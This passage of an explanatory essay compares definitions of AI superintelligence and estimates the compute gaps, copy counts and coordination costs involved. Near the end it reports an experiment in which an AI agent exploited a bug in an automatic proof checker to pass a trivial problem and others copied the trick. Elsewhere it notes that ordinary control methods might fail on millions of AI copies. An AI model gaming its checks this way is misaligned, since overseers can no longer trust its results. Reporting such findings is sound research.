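| Superintelligence | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Those of a large technology company |

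Despite its name, a superhuman AI researcher only has to match the best person's judgement. TED-AI is a demanding version of human-level AGI, so under these definitions the compute gap is between TED-AI and superintelligence.

The project's definition of superintelligence covers more of the checklist than Bostrom's or Good's. It specifies the margin and the people to compare against. For forecasting, the project interprets "virtually all cognitive tasks" as 95% of remote-work jobs in the US, which excludes physical work. The AI gets three months to prepare. Its work must also be better in quality, so running more copies of a TED-AI would not be enough.

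To define the "median professional", the project imagines training everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, to do the job, and takes the median of that group. Using actual professionals instead would make the required lead depend on how many people enter each profession and how good they are. But nobody can run this comparison. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate, and a large technology company's resources are a loose limit on cost.

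### From ranks to standard deviations

Few kinds of work have a scale like the translation test, so the project measures ability by rank. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced real people, for instance from parallel Earths, and finds the percentage the AI would beat. It then converts this percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, where about 84% of people fall below a point one standard deviation above the median, 98% below two and 99.9% below three.

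If s is the number of standard deviations above the median, the condition for superintelligence is:

s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median))

A superintelligence is three times as far above the median as the best person is. In a profession of 10,000 people, the best person is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would be about 11.6 standard deviations above the median, or 7.7 above the best person.

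To turn that into a compute gap, we need to know how many standard deviations AI gains when effective compute rises tenfold. Ryan Greenblatt, whose guess about a millionfold increase Davidson and Houlden used, estimates this gain in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He puts it at about 1.2, or "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

The main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on SAT reading and mathematics, 1.2 on the LSAT (the law school admission test), 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (the graduate school admission test), 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which would make the average gain 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations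 per tenfold increase in effective compute. The same calculation for individual exams gives a range of 0.3 to 1.9.

OpenAI's reasoning models give a similar figure. On competitive programming and the AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 scored about one standard deviation higher than o1-preview, and o3 about one higher than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was about as large. But he is counting compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. If that stage was a small part of all training, total compute rose much less than tenfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in total compute was more than one standard deviation.

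Two other comparisons suggest faster gains. Greenblatt uses a training curve for AlphaGo Zero to estimate a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, though perhaps only 1 when the program plays without search. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6. He gives both comparisons less weight than the record of language models. The brain comparison also has all the weaknesses of Davidson's version.

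His figure of 1.2 is in addition to the extra copies and speed in his millionfold guess, so a developer who cared only about quality could presumably gain somewhat more.

### About eight orders of magnitude

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one standard deviation, the 7.7 standard deviations between the best of 10,000 professionals and a superintelligence require 7.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about 50 million times as much. The table repeats the calculation at other rates.

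| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Compute gap, in orders of magnitude | Years at tenfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 15 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4 |

The gap ranges from about 7,000-fold to more than a quadrillionfold, and the exam results alone span nearly all of that range. If AI speeds up its own development, the times could be far shorter.

The number of people from whom the best is chosen matters less than the AI's starting point. The best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. If each tenfold increase in computation adds one standard deviation, the gap would be 6.5 orders of magnitude for 1,000 people and 9.7 for a million. Superintelligence is 11.6 orders of magnitude away from an AI that only matches the median professional.

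This is a high bar, as Greenblatt's forecast shows. His median guess is that effective compute would rise a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. The AI would start that year slightly below the best humans and end it about 6 standard deviations above them. In his example of a profession with 2 million members, the best person is 5 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be 10 above the best, and this AI would fall well short. Yet he expects millions of very fast copies of it to vastly outcompete the whole world at cognitive work, and the fairly ordinary methods he considers would probably fail to control them. AI could therefore become extremely powerful long before it met the double-gap definition.

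### Standard deviations beyond any person

The calculation assumes that AI keeps gaining standard deviations at a constant rate, even far outside the range of the exams. Redwood Research compares this assumption with the rank-based model that Davidson and Houlden used. Greenblatt expects the rank model to be more accurate near the top of the human range, where AI has advanced more slowly than the constant-rate assumption predicts. Above that range, he thinks the rank model predicts progress that is too slow. For example, he believes the best Go program trainable today with 10²⁵ FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

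That test is weaker than it sounds, because if each Earth has a million Go players, the best player from a billion Earths is only about three standard deviations ahead of the best player from one. Greenblatt guesses that the program would have 3 to 8 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. A gain of 0.4 to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute would therefore be enough to explain his prediction.

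The project assigns standard deviations from ranks, so ability follows a bell curve by definition, whatever its real distribution. This method works only where there are people to rank, and a person 11.6 standard deviations above the median would be about one in 10³⁰. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably stops at 7 to 9 standard deviations, because brains have physical limits.

Taken literally, the project's procedure fails at that limit. An AI that beat every possible human would be at the 100th percentile, or infinitely many standard deviations, and would count as superintelligent as soon as it got there. In a profession of 10,000, that would happen 3 to 5 standard deviations above the best person instead of 7.7. Greenblatt suggests going past the human limit by extending whatever underlying quality makes some people better than others. That is reasonable, but someone first has to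 identify the quality and find a way to measure it.

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by measuring AI progress in gaps the size of the one between the median employee at an AI company and the best few. A superintelligent AI researcher would be two such gaps above the best few. Suppose AI crosses the first gap in two years of ordinary progress. If full automation then brings five years of ordinary progress in one year, AI crosses 2.5 more gaps, which is enough. But suppose AI crossed the first gap in only one year because research was already running three times as fast as usual. That gap took three years of ordinary progress, so another five years would cover only about 1.7 gaps, which is not enough. This method still assumes that AI crosses gaps at a constant rate per year of ordinary progress, and nobody can use it with confidence until AI has crossed the first gap.

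### Research taste

The project's AI Futures Model simulates the path to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers. In the third, it does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

Coding matters less as the simulation goes on, because researchers who can write code instantly still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The later stages depend mainly on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run, so doubling taste increases research effort as much as doubling the number of experiments.

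In the model's central setting in December 2025, the best of 1,000 researchers had 3.7 times the taste of the median one. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, so a superintelligent AI researcher would choose experiments about 14 (3.7²) times as valuable as the best person's. If each standard deviation instead added a fixed amount, the same AI would be only 2.5 times as good as the best person. Both assumptions match the model's figures for the median and the best researcher, and no human data can show which holds above the level of the best researcher.

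Better taste alone can keep progress accelerating if m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, is greater than β, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is the same as in the feedback equation, with m in place of λ. The project's median estimates were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of software improves taste by 19% but raises the research effort needed to keep up the same growth rate by 24%.

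With those values, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1)). This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in other models of self-improvement. However, the estimates are very uncertain, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of the project's simulations.

The same figures imply a rate of improvement that can be compared with Greenblatt's. An m of 0.248 means that a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by 1.77, an improvement of about 1.35 standard deviations. At that rate, going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

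*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives newer estimates. Lifland raised his estimates after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste. The table gives each forecaster's median values. Its last two columns assume that the December figures used Lifland's older slope, and that a year of progress means the same increase in effective compute for every forecaster.

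| Forecaster | Standard deviations of taste gained per year of progress | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

If β is still 0.315, Lifland's new estimate is just short of the threshold for a taste-only singularity, while Halstead's and Kokotajlo's are past it. The gap between the two kinds of AI researcher would be 4.2 orders of magnitude under Lifland's estimate and 3.2 under Kokotajlo's. These forecasters work together and have seen much of the same evidence, but they disagree about whether better taste alone would keep progress accelerating.

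### From automated coder to superintelligence

Some simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and AI becomes superintelligent only after the company gets more chips. Because the model's chip supply keeps growing, a simulation without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly.

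In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were 30% and 60%. They allow for things the model leaves out, including AI's help with designing and making chips and its effects on the wider economy. Lifland expected these to matter more over three years than over one, because building factories takes time. Both periods start with the automated coder, before AI has matched the best researchers, let alone the best experts in other fields, so the step from TED-AI to superintelligence takes up only part of them.

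The conversion from research ability to general ability is the weakest part of these forecasts. The model mainly calculates how good AI is at AI research, and the project says its translation of that into other kinds of work is very rough. Kokotajlo did not have much trust in the model's date for the automated coder, and he trusted the model even less on the speed of this transition.

### The 2026 updates

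In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that they now estimated METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

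In August the forecasters added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coders. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date around May 2028. The present speed-up was uncertain, since Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4-fold, while a METR study found between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, a range METR considered too low.

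A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and the overall forecasts changed little. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecast a somewhat slower path from automated coder to superintelligence, because the model now included the time it takes to retrain an AI with better algorithms, the delay Ord had emphasised.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate and METR's figure for AI's share to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

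Kokotajlo had previously expected the superhuman AI researcher sooner than his coauthors did, with even odds that it would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to reach these dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027, though it moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller effect in May. The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on evidence from a single company, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

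The November forecasts are for TED-AI, which only has to match the best experts, so by the project's own definition they are not predictions of superintelligence in 2027, though they are often described that way. At Greenblatt's rate, TED-AI would still need more than six additional orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach superintelligence in a profession of 10,000 people. AI that had automated its own research might cross that gap quickly, but the chance of TED-AI before 2028 still can't be taken as the chance of superintelligence by then.

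### Objections to the forecasts

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the METR report is evidence only about AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, because progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies cannot easily collect. The METR report gives them no reason to drop that doubt.

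Tadepalli also thinks people overstate how much AI speeds up research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 10–12%.

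The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's staff compared the latest AI with an already useful model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies, but his argument is still a good reason to distrust the 12-fold figure. AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller still after accounting for the extra experiment compute he raised earlier.

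The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also thinks forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, because the METR report largely confirmed what the companies had been saying.

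Another objection is that research taste is more than one skill. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides it into judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale and judging whether the thing being measured has any real value. AI can practise the first skill because a larger experiment soon shows whether it judged correctly. The second is much harder to check. In ronbodkin's model, the first skill improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in Kokotajlo's settings, but the second improves by only 0.5, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve by 3, it arrives 20 months earlier, in June 2027. That difference depends entirely on the figure of 0.5, which is an assumption.

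Tests of the two kinds of judgement have given very different results so far. On P-Zero Research's tasks, which have checkable answers, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in early results. Anthropic's TASTE test measures how well AI predicts which of two proposals for safety research experienced researchers prefer. Opus 5's score on it could be explained by guessing, and the best model, Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance. Human experts scored 77%, or 83% by a stricter comparison that covered only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a modest ability, such as being right 60% of the time. But the results fit ronbodkin's assumption better than a single rate of improvement for all research taste.

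## Google DeepMind: superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts

The AI Futures Project compares AI with the best person in each field, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with a large organisation. Their paper *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and revised in November, requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group that large is comparable to a specialised research field or a big corporation. The ASI must also finish in about a tenth of the time, and be able to do all this for virtually any task that people care about.

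Their AGI is far less capable, performing at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate it with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues, but that level compares AI only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it is unclear whether their AGI matches an ordinary person or an ordinary professional. A system that matched experts at most tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI, and Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

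### Why the experts have the technology of 2010

Limiting the group to 2010 tools keeps the standard from rising as new software appears. Genewein and colleagues also judge that a group with those tools, and with limits on its size and time, could not build an ASI to do the task for it.

Fixing the date at 2010 has two drawbacks. The comparison has to remain hypothetical, because nobody can find 20,000 experts who know nothing from after 2010. The bar is also lower than it sounds, because a company in 2026 has AI to help its staff and could still outperform a system that meets the definition.

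Genewein and colleagues also considered a test they call "human obsolescence", which a system would pass if it did virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it might set a much higher bar, since people with AI tools could keep adding something useful long after AI had overtaken every group of unaided experts. They also thought it would mislead readers into thinking that people no longer mattered. Even if people could add nothing to the system's reasoning, they would still have to use it to produce things they found worthwhile.

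Google DeepMind's definition compares an ASI with a group organized in whatever way makes it perform best, including leaving the job to its most talented member. A committee of 20,000 chess players might play no better than the world champion, but the group can let the champion play, so its level is at least the champion's. At tasks like this, an ASI has to be better than the best individual, and running more copies of a weaker system may not help.

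### 46,000 copies

Genewein and colleagues give no compute threshold for ASI, either in FLOP or as a multiple of what AGI needs. However, they allow an ASI to consist of many copies of one system, and their definition contains enough numbers to estimate roughly how much inference compute that kind of ASI would need.

If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 experts, ten years of their work is 200,000 expert-years, and the ASI has to deliver it in one year. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. A copy that runs day and night works 8,760, or about 4.4 times as many. The number of expert-level copies, each working at human speed, is therefore:

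20,000 × 10 / 4.4 ≈ 46,000

That is 4.7 orders of magnitude more inference compute than one copy uses. The figure would be 4.4 orders with 10,000 experts and 5.3 with 90,000, so the vagueness of "tens of thousands" makes little difference to the estimate.

If each human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, 46,000 copies need 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. About 115,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could supply that.

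The same computing power could instead run 20,000 copies at 2.3 times human speed. Each copy would replace one expert and do ten years of that expert's work in one year. Faster copies use chips somewhat less efficiently, but this doesn't require dividing the project among more workers than the human group had.

### How many copies a developer could run

A developer that has just trained an AI system can use the same chips to run it. By the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes two, the number of copies is:

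copies = 3 × D / (t × v)

D is the number of tokens in the training data, t is the length of the training run in seconds, and v is the number of tokens each copy must process per second to work at human speed. The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

For the hypothetical model described earlier, with 10 trillion training tokens, a 100-day run and copies that each generate ten tokens a second, the formula gives about 350,000 copies. If that model worked at expert level, its developer could run nearly eight times as many copies as the definition requires. If expert work took more than about 76 tokens a second per copy, the developer could not run enough copies to meet the definition.

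The table compares this count with others that use Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. All assume a 100-day training run. The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is Epoch AI's projection of the largest training run possible by 2030.

| Assumptions | Copies on the training chips | Compared with 46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion training tokens, 10 tokens a second per copy | 350,000 | 8 times as many |
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy | 12,000 | A quarter as many |
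| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy | 23 million | 500 times as many |
| The same, but each task takes 1,000 times as much computation | 23,000 | Half as many |

The last row covers an AI system that reaches human level only by thinking at great length, making mistakes and correcting them. The first AGI may well work this way, though its developer would have a strong incentive to make it more efficient.

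Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, made a much larger estimate in 2022. He wrote that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Even 300 million copies would be about 6,500 times as many as the definition requires. A training run of 10³¹ FLOP would use enough computation to run that many for a year if each copy needed Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But if the first expert-level system took only 10²⁷ FLOP to train, that much computation could run about 32,000 copies for a year, slightly fewer than the definition requires. The less computation it takes to train AGI, the fewer copies its developer can run at first, unless each copy also takes less computation to run.

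Besides the chips they used for training, developers could use the chips that serve their customers, and they could rent more. A company whose AI could do any remote job would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid most other chip customers, although existing contracts would slow this down.

The number of copies would also grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that could run only one expert-level copy at first could run 46,000 a little over three years later. If the copies' abilities added up, AI might therefore reach the ASI bar as soon as it reached expert level, or within a few years of doing so.

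### Duplicated effort

Human experts also duplicate each other's work and spend time in meetings, so these problems raise the number of copies needed only if they affect AI more than people, or if the AI group is larger. Davidson roughly guessed that ten times as many researchers make progress 4.6 times as fast. At that rate, matching 20,000 experts at ten times their pace would take about 70,000 copies at human speed instead of 46,000, which raises the gap by only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

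Copies of the same model may duplicate far more than people do, because they learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. For agents whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard statistical formula gives the equivalent number of independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between agents, ρ, is 0.1, ten agents give as much evidence as about five independent ones. Even 46,000 agents give no more evidence than ten independent ones, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ.

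*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this loss in real systems. The title refers to an old finding that people put in less effort as their group grows. A small pilot gives two numbers, c and β, that predict how many agents in a larger team will contribute independent evidence. Extra agents still help if β is positive, but the number of independent contributors has a hard limit if β is close to zero. The two numbers also show whether a change such as mixing different models makes the team more diverse.

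This ceiling applies when many agents answer the same question. It matters less when they divide a project into different parts, as a research field does. Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their collective intelligence mainly to working in parallel and specialising. Today's AI teams benefit mostly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions. It is an open question whether a group of near-identical copies can gain much from specialising.

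### Coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents on six sets of multi-step tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four ways of organising a team. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table compares the best and worst kinds of team with a single agent on five of the six sets.

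| Tasks | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the video game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, a team of agents could check different sources at the same time, whereas a single agent had to check them one after another and covered less. The Minecraft tasks were sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stones into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and used most of its budget on messages about a job that only the crafting agent needed to do.

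Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, as an expert presumably would. But they made each team split one agent's budget, while the calculation for ASI gives every copy a full budget. Their experiments show that splitting a small job can be wasteful, not that 46,000 copies with full budgets would do worse than one on a job that would occupy 20,000 people for a decade.

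Their measurements of overhead are more directly relevant. Coordination added 58% to 515% to the work of a single agent, depending on the type of team. If the 515% overhead applied to the whole group, the gap would grow from 4.7 to about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

But overhead may increase with the size of the group. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as researchers added agents, and the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. On logic and abstract algebra, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 model dropped by 27% between one agent and eight. If computation kept growing with the square of the number of agents, 46,000 agents would need about two billion times as much as one, and the gap would be 9.3 orders of magnitude.

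This would happen only if every member had to read what every other member wrote, which no sensible organisation would require. If each group of ten agents had a manager, each group of ten managers had another, and so on, the managers would add only about 11% to the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests the Surgical Team Model, a broadly similar structure that limits who communicates with whom, and finds that it can control overhead as teams grow.

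Large human organisations lose a lot of information as each level of the hierarchy summarises for the next. Organisations made up of AIs might lose less. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, because AI can take in information quickly. Copies of an AI can also share exact memories, and the developer can start or stop them within moments. Nobody has measured how well these advantages work in a group of tens of thousands of AIs, and experiments with eight agents are poor evidence either way.

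### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others have finished. If only half of a task can run in parallel, adding agents can't more than double the speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this by giving AI teams tasks with different numbers of dependencies between the parts. The researchers assigned the parts in advance to keep coordination simple. Teams still sped up less when some parts depended on others, and gained almost no speed when nearly every part did.

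Faster copies can get round this problem when the steps involve only thinking, but they can't shorten a physical process. If the experts spent 18 months of their ten years waiting for patients to respond to a drug, an ASI that needed the same trial could not finish in one year. An ASI can reach the required speed only if the steps it can't speed up or avoid took at most a tenth of the experts' time. Many problems in medicine, ecology and engineering probably don't meet this condition, so no level of intelligence may be enough to solve them at that speed. How much this matters depends on how many exceptions "virtually all" tasks allows.

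### From median to expert

The calculation also assumes that each copy is as capable as an expert, while Genewein and colleagues start from an AGI at the median human level. A large group of average people may never design a jet engine, however well they cooperate. Tadepalli's doubt that any number of first-year students could match a leading AI researcher applies here too.

Letting each copy think for longer is one possible remedy, but Genewein and colleagues note that the benefit soon levels off in today's models. In METR's data, an eight-hour software task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task when a person does it, but AI agents gain less and less from extra spending, until more computation hardly lengthens the tasks they can complete.

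Specialised training is more promising. A developer could train one copy on the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice in a field, then duplicate it as often as necessary. The developer would pay for the training only once, whereas a university has to train every engineer separately.

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute gives a rough estimate of the extra training compute. If an expert is two standard deviations above the median professional, reaching expert level takes 1.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the slowest rate considered earlier, 0.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it takes four. Going from this AGI to ASI would then take roughly two to four orders of magnitude more effective training compute to reach expert level, and about five orders of magnitude more inference compute to run enough experts. Adding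 the two would be misleading, because training happens once, while the copies use compute for as long as they run.

### Four routes and the compute they use

Besides running many copies, Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to ASI: scaling up models, finding new paradigms and self-improvement. Developers can pursue all four at once, and progress on one may speed up the others.

Scaling means training larger models on more data, so it mainly requires training compute. It is the only route with past trends to extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues think developers could in principle increase effective compute and model size by a few more orders of magnitude in the coming years, but they don't know how much more intelligent this would make the models. Larger models cost more to run, so developers who want models to think for a long time may increase model size more slowly.

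A new paradigm would be a major departure from today's method of pretraining a large network and then refining it. Finding one would take compute for experiments, possibly a lot, because a better method may show its advantage only at large scale. Developers would have to test it at that scale with chips and software designed for the old method. Once found, the new method could reduce training and inference compute by an amount nobody can predict. If it used analogue or brain-like hardware, measuring its compute in FLOP might be difficult.

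Collectives mainly need inference compute. A developer could organise a collective of AI agents, or one could emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services. In a market, different companies might own the agents, and no single developer would have to pay for the whole superintelligence. It would also be harder to say where such a system began and ended, or to count the computation it used.

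Self-improvement uses all three kinds of compute, in proportions that depend on what the AI improves. Genewein and colleagues compare the possibilities to forms of human evolution:

- In the genetic form, AI rewrites its own code or designs better chips. It needs experiments to find improvements, and usually a new training run to benefit from them.
- In the cultural form, AI spends inference compute on proofs, software tools and other work that later systems can reuse or learn from. AlphaZero improved in this way, by training on games it had played, while its design stayed the same.
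- In the cooperative form, specialisation saves resources, and the group uses them to add members or specialise further.

In recent history, humans became more capable mainly through cultural and cooperative evolution, because genes change slowly. The balance could be different for AI, which can change its own design quickly. A forecast that considers only better algorithms might still miss gains from cultural and cooperative evolution.

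### What could stop progress

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stall at exactly human level, because several obstacles would all have to prove impossible to overcome. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They can't rule out a much faster transition through self-improvement.

They are relatively unworried about research getting harder as a field matures. Thorstad cites an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, which would take about 18 times as many researchers to offset. Training more people takes years, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. This argument covers only the thinking part of research, since the AI researchers would still need experiments. Rising costs and deliberate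 slowdowns by governments are harder to assess, because both depend on politics and on how much money AI earns.

#### Running out of data

The supply of human-written text is growing more slowly than the amount of data needed to train ever larger models. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text within this decade. Training models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output is a poor substitute, because the models can stop improving or even get worse.

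Developers can avoid this by improving a model's output before training on it. The model uses extra inference compute to search for better answers, the developer keeps the best ones, and the next model learns to produce them directly. Simulations can also provide training data. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a vast set of automatically generated tasks in a virtual world.

These methods make up for a shortage of data by using more computation. AlphaZero, for example, used far more chips to generate games than to train on them. If ASI had to create most of its own training data, a forecast that counted only the final training run could greatly underestimate the computation required. The methods work best where a program can recognise a good answer, so data could still run short in fields where checking an answer requires a slow experiment.

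#### Evaluation beyond human level

AI developers improve their systems by measuring them, and most tests compare a system with human answers or rely on human judges. These tests work poorly once a system is better than the people who mark it. The DeepMind definition does not solve this problem. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system against large groups of experts working for years would be completely impractical, so people might not immediately recognise an ASI.

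Automatic tests scale better, but capable systems find their flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Checking answers is supposed to be easy in mathematics, so the risk is presumably greater in fields with vaguer standards.

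Some of the agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers concluded that the group could have contained the problem if the whistleblowers had been able to impose penalties or call in a human. AI may therefore be able to help evaluate itself, provided the monitors don't join in the cheating.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest having AI write new tests, or making systems compete with one another. Competition has worked well in chess, where ratings kept rising long after programs had overtaken people. But competition shows only which system is stronger, and a general ASI would need contests that cover far more than one game. Another option is open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Progress on these is hard to fake, but results arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. If the feedback is poor, more training compute could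 make a system better at passing tests without making it more intelligent.

#### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's coauthors, proposes a limit on what AI can learn from people. Language models train on concepts that humans have already extracted from the world, such as force, gravity and cause. The models may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. If so, their rapid progress on tests shows mastery of existing human knowledge and might slow sharply when they reach the edge of that knowledge.

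Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to discover general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

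The thought experiment is suggestive, but nobody can run it as described, because there isn't that much pre-Newtonian text. It also sets an unfair standard for a single system, since getting from pre-Newtonian science to relativity took many generations of people, who could make new observations along the way. Hassabis's version is fairer, because one person did what it requires.

AlphaGo Zero discovered new patterns of play without learning from human games, which is evidence against a general barrier. Genewein and colleagues class this kind of achievement as exploring a space that people had already defined, because humans invented the rules of Go. They think ASI may have to create entirely new ways of thinking, as the founders of quantum theory did.

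They offer two replies to the barrier. One is that AI could learn by interacting with the world, as people do, instead of mostly reading about it. It would then have to test new concepts in real experiments, which could limit progress in some fields to the speed of laboratory work.

Their other reply is that a large group could far surpass human abilities even if no single copy did. This is convincing for work that needs only existing concepts, such as most engineering, but less so for fundamental science, because the human experts in the definition can invent new concepts during their ten years. A group of 46,000 copies that all lack this ability might lose to them, and adding more copies would not obviously help.
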